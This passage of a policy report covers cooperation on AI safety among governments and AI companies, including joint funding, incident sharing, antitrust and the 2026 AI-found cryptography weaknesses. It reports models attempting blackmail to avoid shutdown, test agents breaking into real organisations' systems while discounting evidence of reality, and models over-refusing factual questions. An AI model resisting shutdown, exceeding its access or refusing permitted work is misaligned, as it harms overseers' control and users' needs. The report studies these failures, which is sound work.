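Two institutes with fully independent methods would have a 91% chance, better than ten that share a weakness. So governments would do best to have one or two institutes run each routine test and share the results with the rest. The institutes could then use the time saved to run tests of their own design. This works only if each institute knows what the others have tried. The NSA's classified tests are a problem because institutes that cannot see them may unknowingly repeat them, and nobody outside can use the results as a check.

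## Case studies: joint research and information sharing

Governments and AI companies also pool resources for research and tell each other about dangers they have found. Britain has the largest recent examples of joint funding. Rival companies share much of this information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will use frontier models against biological threats. Its first two tasks are to detect new threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists what each partner will provide.

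| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| British government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, plus trusted access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Joint research, and possibly access to Gemini and specialised science models |
| Basecamp Research, a British AI biology company | Access to its models, and expertise |

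Public agencies for human health, animal health and defence will work with the Lab, as will the medicines regulator. This would combine the groups' strengths more fully than any of the other cases, since the agencies know the threats and the companies have the models. The Lab is still only a plan, however. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that the government had not named a director, a site or a start date, or said over what period it would spend its £100 million.

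### What credits buy

A credit is a prepaid allowance for using a company's models or computers. The Lab could use credits to have a model read thousands of disease reports or suggest vaccine designs, but not to pay a biologist, rent a laboratory or run a clinical trial.

If the Lab spent the government's money evenly over five years, and each researcher cost £200,000 a year including laboratory space and materials, it could employ 100 people, each with about £400,000 of company support a year. That might suit a team that mostly analyses data. But vaccine development needs a lot of laboratory and clinical work, so the Lab could run out of cash long before it used up its credits.

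Credits usually cost the donor less than their face value. If a company charges £100 for model use that costs it £40 to supply, £100 million of credits costs it £40 million. The credits are worth the full £100 million to the Lab only if it would have bought that much anyway. Credits also tie researchers to the supplier that donates them, though the Lab will have two suppliers.

Smaller grants can be just as heavily weighted toward credits. OpenAI committed $1 million in total to a set of new grants, Scientific American reported, and each recipient could also get up to $1 million in credits. One recipient, the security nonprofit NTI, planned to use its credits to tag information so that it could analyse more of it. Credits suit this task well because its main cost is running the model.

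Computing power is more flexible than model credits because researchers who have their own can run any open model and examine its inner workings, whereas customers of a closed model normally see only its answers. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British academic laboratories $250 million worth of computing power over five years for research on the safety of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). Like model credits, this is capacity rather than cash, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) noted.

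Trusted access may be the most valuable part of the companies' offer to the Lab, because public versions of models refuse many questions about dangerous biology and ordinary customers cannot pay to remove that restriction. OpenAI will provide access through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI pays the access costs of vetted teams working on early warning, diagnostics and vaccines.

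### Who sets the Lab's agenda

The government chose the Lab's mission and its first two tasks. It says the Lab will have enough autonomy to work as quickly as a company and will be supported by a scientific advisory committee, with details to be announced later. It has not said that OpenAI or Anthropic can choose projects.

The companies could still influence the agenda without trying to. A director with plenty of credits and little cash will find it easier to fund projects that rely on AI than projects that rely on laboratory work, even when the laboratory work would save more lives. The companies also decide which models the Lab can use and under what restrictions.

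Conflicts of interest should be limited at first, because the Lab will be building defences rather than judging its donors' products. They would become serious if the Lab began testing whether those companies' models help people make biological weapons. AISI is better suited to that testing because the government funds it.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's Alignment Project gives researchers money and computing power to work on making AI systems act as people intend. AISI launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and new partners brought the total to £27 million by February 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, about a fifth. The 16 funders include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several philanthropic funds, and four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft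 and Amazon Web Services.

More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed in the first round. AISI shortlisted 101, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and then had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals. It funded 60, or at most 7.5% of applicants. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Three of the projects show how varied the work is:

- LawZero is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, with both communicating in ordinary language that people can read.
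- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules, incentives and control over what an AI system remembers could affect its behaviour.
- Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which could make them easier to predict.

These projects are unlikely to fail for the same reason, which is the main benefit of spreading money across approaches. OpenAI's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, similarly argued in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

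A joint fund also saves applicants from applying to 16 funders separately and keeps those funders from unknowingly paying for the same project. But if the panel has a blind spot, the proposals it wrongly rejects lose all 16 funders at once. Conflicts of interest are also harder to avoid. Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board and founded LawZero, which received a grant. AISI did not say in its announcement whether he took part in that decision.

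So far the project has delivered grants and support rather than research results. The first awards date from February 2026, so most of the work is less than a year old, and AISI has described only the teams' plans. Some grants are also short. Four Canadian projects each received $165,000 for one year, with a possible second, according to CIFAR, the Canadian research institute that helps fund them.

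In February the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) promised a second funding round for that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. If researchers cannot count on another round, they have less reason to build a team around the first.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum funds outside research and runs a private channel for its members to share information about dangers.

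The research money comes from the AI Safety Fund, which the founding companies and several philanthropists set up in October 2023 with just over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, names 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. Two recipients are studying groups of interacting AI agents, a likely research gap. But the fund had requested these proposals in late 2024, about a year before it announced the recipients, and some research questions could change a good deal in that time.

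The fund was also more independent at first. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed it until Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum, an industry body, now manages a fund meant to support independent tests of its members' products. It could reduce this conflict of interest by letting outside reviewers make the final funding decisions.

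The Forum has paid for some research outside the fund. In June 2025 it announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio were funding a large laboratory study of whether an AI model helps novices carry out expert biological tasks. The study is a good candidate for joint funding because every developer needs the answer and none gains much of an advantage by paying for it alone.

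The information-sharing agreement dates from March 2025. It covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in frontier models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and dangerous capabilities, including those relevant to weapons, hacking and autonomous action. Recipients may use this information only for nine safety and security purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum lists in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They may use it to improve a safeguard or design a safety test, for example, but not to make a model more attractive to customers.

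The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of attacks on safeguards, and safety protocols, and that these exchanges supported improvements to their models. This is evidence that competitors can share sensitive findings, but it is the Forum's own account. It doesn't include the number of exchanges, how quickly companies acted on them, or an example that an outsider could check.

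The channel may help the six members share information with each other but exclude everyone else. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that he had joined because information about risks would need trusted ways to get from industry to the public and policymakers. The Forum publishes general guidance, but as of May it had tested the private channel only among its members. It planned to include other frontier companies next and to explore sharing with governments.

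### Announced and delivered

In August 2026 an alliance that includes Nvidia proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for information about threats from AI agents (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety problems (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The three companies have since planned a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to people familiar with the plan cited in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

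| Arrangement | Delivered | Announced or planned |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | Funding commitments | Staff, site and research |
| Nvidia's computing for Britain | A five-year pledge | About $50 million of computing a year |
| Alignment Project | 60 grants | Research results; other AISI grants |
| AI Safety Fund | Two rounds of grants | Narrower projects with the remaining money |
| Forum's private channel | Exchanges among six companies | Other companies, perhaps governments |
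| SAFE | A proposal | An exchange for findings about AI agents |
| Three-company standards body | Talks | Launch by early 2027 |

The newest arrangements have the most money but have had little time to produce anything. The older ones have produced more with much less money. If the Forum's channel, SAFE and the standards body all collect reports about the same weaknesses, the companies will also need to coordinate the three, or a security team may have to report the same flaw to each.

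### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models for the other, so that the tests would measure the models' own behaviour. They published the results on 27 August as *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*.

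| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main subjects | Flattery, help with misuse, self-preservation, undermining oversight | Conflicting instructions, resistance to attacks on safeguards, made-up answers, scheming |
| Reassuring result | o3 behaved as well as Claude models or better overall | Claude models handled conflicting instructions well |
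| Worrying result | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse | Claude models resisted attacks on their safeguards less well than o3 and o4-mini |

Anthropic and OpenAI emphasised different failures. Anthropic tested models in long simulated situations where they could act badly, and found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more cooperative with harmful requests than Claude or o3. OpenAI asked factual questions, and in some tests Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of them, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

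The exercise showed that each company had tests that revealed weaknesses in the other's released models. Each developer had either missed these weaknesses in its own tests or not considered them serious enough to stop the release. It is harder to tell which ones each had missed, because neither company published a full list of what it already knew about its own models. OpenAI, for example, already knew about flattery, since it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o for that reason in April.

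Comparing the companies' scores would be unfair. Developers use their own tests to find and fix problems, so a model is usually better prepared for its maker's tests than for a rival's. Anthropic also could not read the private reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, which might have explained some of their behaviour.

Some failures appeared in both companies' models. In Anthropic's simulations, models from each company sometimes tried to blackmail the person in charge to avoid a shutdown. Companies that train models in similar ways may produce models with similar faults, so testing each other's models does not replace testing by someone who uses different methods. But it takes few resources, and the companies did it without a new institution or a change in the law. They would gain more from testing models before release, when the developer can still fix the problems the other company finds.

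### Models that entered outside systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, four members of the Frontier Model Forum had similar accidents. Their AI agents, which were supposed to be working in test environments, entered the systems of real organisations.

| Company | What became public | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | July, with more details in August |
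| Anthropic | Claude models entered outside systems in four incidents | 30 July to 9 September |
| Meta | A model broke into another company | August |
| Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems | September |

The OpenAI dates come from *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). CNN reported Meta's incident and The Indian Express reported Google's. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. It judged that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

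Any developer testing a model should confirm that the test environment is closed, rather than assume it is or rely on the model to detect that it isn't. Developers can also search the records of old tests for accidents that nobody noticed at the time.

Earlier sharing might have helped, but this can only be inferred, because the dates above are mostly dates of disclosure and the public record does not show what the companies told each other privately. A warning could have prevented only later accidents, but it could also have prompted every developer to check its old records at once, instead of over about two months. The organisations whose systems the agents had entered could then have started repairs sooner.

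A general reminder to isolate dangerous tests would arguably have changed little, because security teams already know to do this. A detailed account of how a competent rival had got it wrong would probably have been more persuasive, since it would have shown that the usual checks were not enough.

It is also unclear whether the Forum's agreement covers such accidents. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. An agent that breaks into a company has shown a dangerous capability, but a mistake in a developer's own test settings may not fit any of the three categories. Yet the Forum argued in May that voluntary channels suit near-misses and minor incidents better than formal reporting does. Explicitly adding accidents during tests to the agreement would make clear that it covers them.

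Californian officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a research organisation. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI concluded that current rules do not reliably help the whole industry learn from incidents. OpenAI and more than 130 other companies later called for a coordinated response to AI-enabled threats, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*.

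### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without considering any benefits, but weigh the benefits of most others against the harm. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, identifies four possible problems with joint safety work: limiting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information.

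The antitrust risk depends heavily on what the companies agree to do. Telling a rival about a way around its safeguards takes nothing away from customers, but agreeing to delay a new model does, at least in the short run, and looks much more like cartel behaviour. Testing each other's models carries relatively little risk, provided the companies don't discuss prices or release plans.

Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter cooperation. American law makes this worse by letting private plaintiffs claim three times their losses. Suppose a joint project is worth $20 million to a company but carries a 1% chance of losing a lawsuit over $1 billion of harm. The expected cost is 1% of $3 billion, or $30 million, so the company stays out. If it were liable only for actual losses, the expected cost would be $10 million and it would take part.

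The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts in antitrust cases to weigh the benefits of joint research and development, and companies that notify the government in advance are normally liable only for actual losses. Felstead proposes new legislation based on existing frameworks for joint research and information sharing, along with clearer guidance from regulators. There is now less guidance, because the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a narrower proposal to create an exemption for AI companies that share information about threats, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*.

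Others doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Forum's channel and the 2025 tests support this view, because both went ahead without an exemption. In 2014, the antitrust agencies also said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems.

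In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate the pace of AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI down, and used both statements in their complaint. The case shows that a company can face legal costs for discussing coordination in public, whether or not the allegation is true.

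Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration objected that the companies wanted protection from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the exemption request a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

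These criticisms are much stronger against a broad exemption for a slowdown than against a narrow one for sharing information about threats. By asking for both at the same time, the companies may have made the narrow one harder to get. Even *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate hosted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, America's main business lobby, treats the need for special protection as an open question.

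### Trade secrets

A company that shares information about a weakness in its model may also reveal how it built the model. The Forum's limits on the use of shared information help reduce this risk, but they depend on trust because a rival's engineers cannot forget what they have read.

OpenAI and Anthropic faced the problem of separating safety testing from competition soon after they had tested each other's models. Wired reported in *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025) that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access because it believed OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. The distinction was sensible, but the same test of a model's coding ability can help a rival judge the model's danger or copy its strengths.

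Fear of regulators, like fear of rivals, can discourage companies from sharing information. The Forum warns that companies will share less if telling each other about a problem automatically obliges them to report it to the government. Its members have an obvious interest in avoiding such obligations, but regulators could still accept part of the argument. They could base the duty to report on the incident itself, rather than on whether the company had discussed it with others, so that keeping quiet would not exempt a company from reporting.

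### The dismissals at OpenAI

Agreements between organisations work only if their employees feel free to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

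The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have permission to work with an evaluator and still send it information that company policy forbids sharing. Outsiders can't judge whether that happened without seeing the messages and the policy.

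The effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. If staff cannot tell what they may share, the cautious ones will share less than they are allowed to, and evaluators will hear less about problems that have not yet reached a formal report. Without settling the dispute, OpenAI could reduce that risk by giving staff who work with an evaluator a written list of what they may share, naming a person who can quickly approve anything else, and promising not to punish honest mistakes made within those rules.

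## Case study: separate discoveries in cryptography by two companies

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptography used to protect internet traffic. They told the US government, but nobody has publicly identified the affected methods. In November, Anthropic also published other cryptographic results in full, so within a few months it had disclosed some findings privately and others publicly.

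### What the cryptography protects

Cryptography scrambles information so that only the intended recipient can read it. It also lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone altered it. People rely on it when they log in to a bank account, join a Wi-Fi network or make a private call, as Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

In public-key cryptography, each user has two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The private key can also produce a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key. The security depends on a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. RSA, one widely used method, relies on multiplying two prime numbers with hundreds of digits. A computer can do this in an instant, but no published method lets an ordinary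 computer recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different calculation, with points on a curve, and works with much shorter keys.

A mathematical weakness is a faster way to do the reverse calculation, and it can matter long before anyone can use it. The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 11 trillion years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. At the same speed, a new method that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take 40,000 years, and cryptographers might call the curve broken even though nobody could read a message. A method that needed 2⁸⁰ steps would take two weeks.

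A large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could break both RSA and elliptic curves. Nobody has built one that is large enough. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but uses mathematics meant to withstand quantum ones, as described in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. The two main ones, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In simplified form, a user publishes a table of numbers A and a list b, where

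b = As + e.

Here, s is the secret and e is a list of small random errors. School algebra would recover s if there were no errors, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover it when they are present.

### Private reports and public warnings

In a joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said their researchers had found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, reported them promptly to the US government, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traced the private talks back to the summer and reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

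On 2 December the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), its guidance told them to find and remove several older methods, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies. The guidance did not say that anyone had broken these methods, and none of them were approved for national security systems.

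Eight technology companies endorsed the advice that day. The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

The companies' plans for their own systems suggest that they take the weaknesses seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected the switch to post-quantum cryptography to take several more years, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. An executive order from June 2026 requires the most important government systems to make the same switch by 2030 for key exchange and by 2031 for signatures.

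### Did both companies find the same weakness?

The public does not know. The companies wrote of "weaknesses" and the British centre's chief technical officer spoke of "a discovery", but neither term answers the question.

If both companies found the same weakness, the second discovery confirms the first and shows that other teams could find it too. If they found different ones, little of their work overlapped, but there may be more weaknesses that current models could find. Both possibilities suggest that such discoveries would be hard to keep secret for long. The time between the two discoveries would help outsiders judge how quickly a third team might follow, but the companies are withholding their exact timelines.

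It is also unclear whether either company knew of the other's finding before going to the government. The companies could have told each other through the Frontier Model Forum's private channel, which covers dangerous capabilities.

The companies could preserve evidence of the dates without revealing anything useful to attackers. Each could publish a cryptographic hash of its research notes, a short fingerprint that a computer can easily calculate from a document but cannot turn back into the document. When the notes became public, anyone could check that they matched the fingerprint.

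### Did the NSA ask for a pause?

News organisations have reported, citing anonymous sources, that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The New York Times, which reported the request on 3 December, said the agency also asked them to confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the NSA. The request was weeks old by then, and neither the companies nor the NSA had publicly confirmed or denied it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

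Reuters, in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), then cited two people who said that Google's research had also come to a standstill in November. One of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei also reported a request from the administration but wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. These accounts may share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be. Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) noted that The Next Web had not verified the Reuters report.

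Reuters' sources also described rules that the NSA was considering:

- people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work;
- companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms;
- the NSA would get a first look at significant code-breaking results.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Security expert Christopher Soghoian described the pauses as a shutdown imposed by the NSA. Reuters reported only a request, although a request from an intelligence agency can be hard to refuse.

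In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to stop models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. They also said they test models' cryptographic abilities before release because early discovery gives defenders time to act. They did not mention a request or a pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds and "who sees what when".

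The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It described its work with the companies as protection against foreign spies. This response does not amount to a denial of the specific request, because an agency could ask companies to pause one sensitive line of research and still believe that it was not slowing technology as a whole.

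### The lattice papers of 30 November

Anthropic handled another set of results much more openly. An internal Claude model had found them while working on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The company first shared them with the US government and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers. It then published four papers, one describing a new attack and three supporting the security of some kinds of lattice systems, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

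The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. Structured lattices have repeating patterns that make keys smaller but may also help an attacker. For a problem of size n, an exponential method might take 2ⁿ steps, while a quasi-polynomial one might take n raised to the power log₂ n. When n is 1,000, these are about 10³⁰¹ and 10³⁰ steps. Both numbers are enormous, but the second grows far more slowly as n increases, so larger keys give less protection than designers had hoped. These are textbook formulas, not the running time of Anthropic's algorithm.

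The program Lean can verify the proofs, so readers did not have to trust Anthropic or Claude to get each step right. But a correct proof does not establish whether the theorem threatens the standards people use. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

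Within four days, an organisation choosing new encryption could consult the proofs, an expert assessment and an official position on the published findings, but it has only official warnings about the secret ones. Soghoian (2026) pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's statement of confidence appears to concern only Anthropic's published work.

Publishing the papers did add to the confusion. People mixed up the two sets of findings, and rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken RSA. When the official warning came two days after the papers, Matishak and Martin could not tell whether it referred to the papers. The officials could have prevented much of this by saying that the warning concerned something else. The companies said so three days later.

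The lattice papers were also easier to publish openly. Their attack needs a quantum computer that does not exist, so criminals could not use it immediately, whereas the weaknesses that were kept secret might help someone with an ordinary computer. Openness was especially valuable for the lattice papers because they concern the standards that governments want everyone to adopt.

### When secrecy helps defenders

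Secrecy is most useful when defenders need a long time to respond, and replacing cryptography takes much longer than installing a software patch. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes an NSA estimate that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems. Attackers can also collect encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a method becomes available. In its 2 December press release, reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the NSA warned that adversaries are already doing this.

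The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test for such cases. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years that its owner needs to replace the cryptography, and z the number of years until an attacker can break it. Some data will become readable too soon if

x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 10 years and needs 4 years to change its systems. Its records are safe only if no attacker can break the old cryptography for 14 years. If an attacker can break it after 12 years, records that the hospital encrypted in the last two years before the change will become readable too early.

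Keeping a weakness secret may delay attackers by d years. But it may also delay defenders by m years, because owners can't decide what to replace first if they don't know which methods are weak. By this test, secrecy helps only if d is greater than m. Most of the dispute over the 2026 findings is about how large d and m are.

The argument for restriction is that d could be large. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. If only a small team has the results, spies have fewer people and computers to target. A published method would help every attacker, including those who could never have found it themselves. Even a partial account could help, since a weakness is easier to find when one knows where to look.

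Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, disagreed with slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she favoured careful disclosure but argued that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not, and that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

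The timing supports them. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese teams were working on the same problem, a two-month pause could use up about two-thirds of that lead, or less if American researchers had a larger lead in cryptography than in AI generally. Either way, a lead of months is short compared with the years that many organisations need to replace their systems.

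Secrecy also makes the threat hard for outsiders to judge. Officials have not said which algorithms have weaknesses or how serious they are, as Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Experts have filled the gap with advice and guesses, which Soghoian collected:

| Person | What he told the public |
|---|---|
| Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare | He received a briefing; assume that RSA and elliptic curves are affected |
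| Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA | People are reading too much into the warnings |
| Filippo Valsorda, maintainer of a cryptographic library | The NSA's guidance suggests an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves |
| Bruce Schneier, security writer | A reliable source told him that P-256, a common elliptic curve, was broken in the cryptographers' sense |

An organisation that followed Prince would start replacing most of its public-key cryptography, while one that followed Joyce might keep to its existing schedule. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in value after the official announcement. Soghoian worried that rushed changes would cost more and could take important systems offline. But Google and Mozilla sped up their own plans, so a vague warning may shorten y for companies with enough staff to act on it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant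 encryption*, stressed the value of designing systems so that owners can easily swap algorithms. This would shorten y whichever method turned out to be weak.

The NSA's judgement is harder to trust because the agency both protects American communications and breaks other people's codes, so it can benefit from a weakness that remains secret. Soghoian asked whether the agency had known about the 2026 weaknesses before the companies did, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. The proposed rules could also exclude many experts. Reuters' second source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

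Goldwasser distinguishes withholding a working attack from stopping the research, whereas a blanket restriction would do both. Withholding an attack while people change their systems is easy to justify, but stopping the research is harder to defend because the weaknesses remain and rivals can keep looking for them. The best argument for a pause is that spies could steal each new finding, so pausing for a few weeks might make sense while a company improves its security. A longer pause needs evidence that rivals are far behind, which nobody has published.

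A third option, between secrecy and publication, is for the companies to give the secret findings to the panel that reviewed the lattice papers. Its members could then publish their view of how soon organisations should retire each method, without describing the attack. This would reveal which methods are weak, but attackers can already get some idea of that from the NSA's guidance.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

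The British intelligence agency GCHQ invented public-key cryptography before university researchers did and kept it secret until 1997. James Ellis, one of the inventors, wrote an account of the invention in 1987, *The History of Non-Secret Encryption*, which GCHQ released ten years later.

| Idea | At GCHQ | In universities |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
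| A method based on multiplying primes | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman (RSA), 1977 |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| Digital signatures | Not in the papers GCHQ released | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

Secrecy delayed public knowledge of the ideas by at most six years, because university researchers discovered them independently. It probably delayed GCHQ's own use of them for longer. The calculations were slow on the equipment of the time, and in 1976 Williamson wrote that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he had no proof that it was secure. Nobody could prove that RSA was secure either, but after it was published, mathematicians around the world tried to break it and failed, which gave people a reason to rely on it.

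The secrecy seems to have protected little. Earlier publication would have helped foreign governments hide their messages, so GCHQ may have preserved some intelligence for a few years. But the discovery was a defensive technique, and keeping it secret withheld it from banks and businesses as well as from adversaries.

The American government's reaction to the university research resembles the 2026 dispute. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned an engineering society that publishing this research might break arms-export rules. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The "first look" now under discussion is similar, though it would apply to companies with far more resources than a university mathematics department.

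### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the NSA

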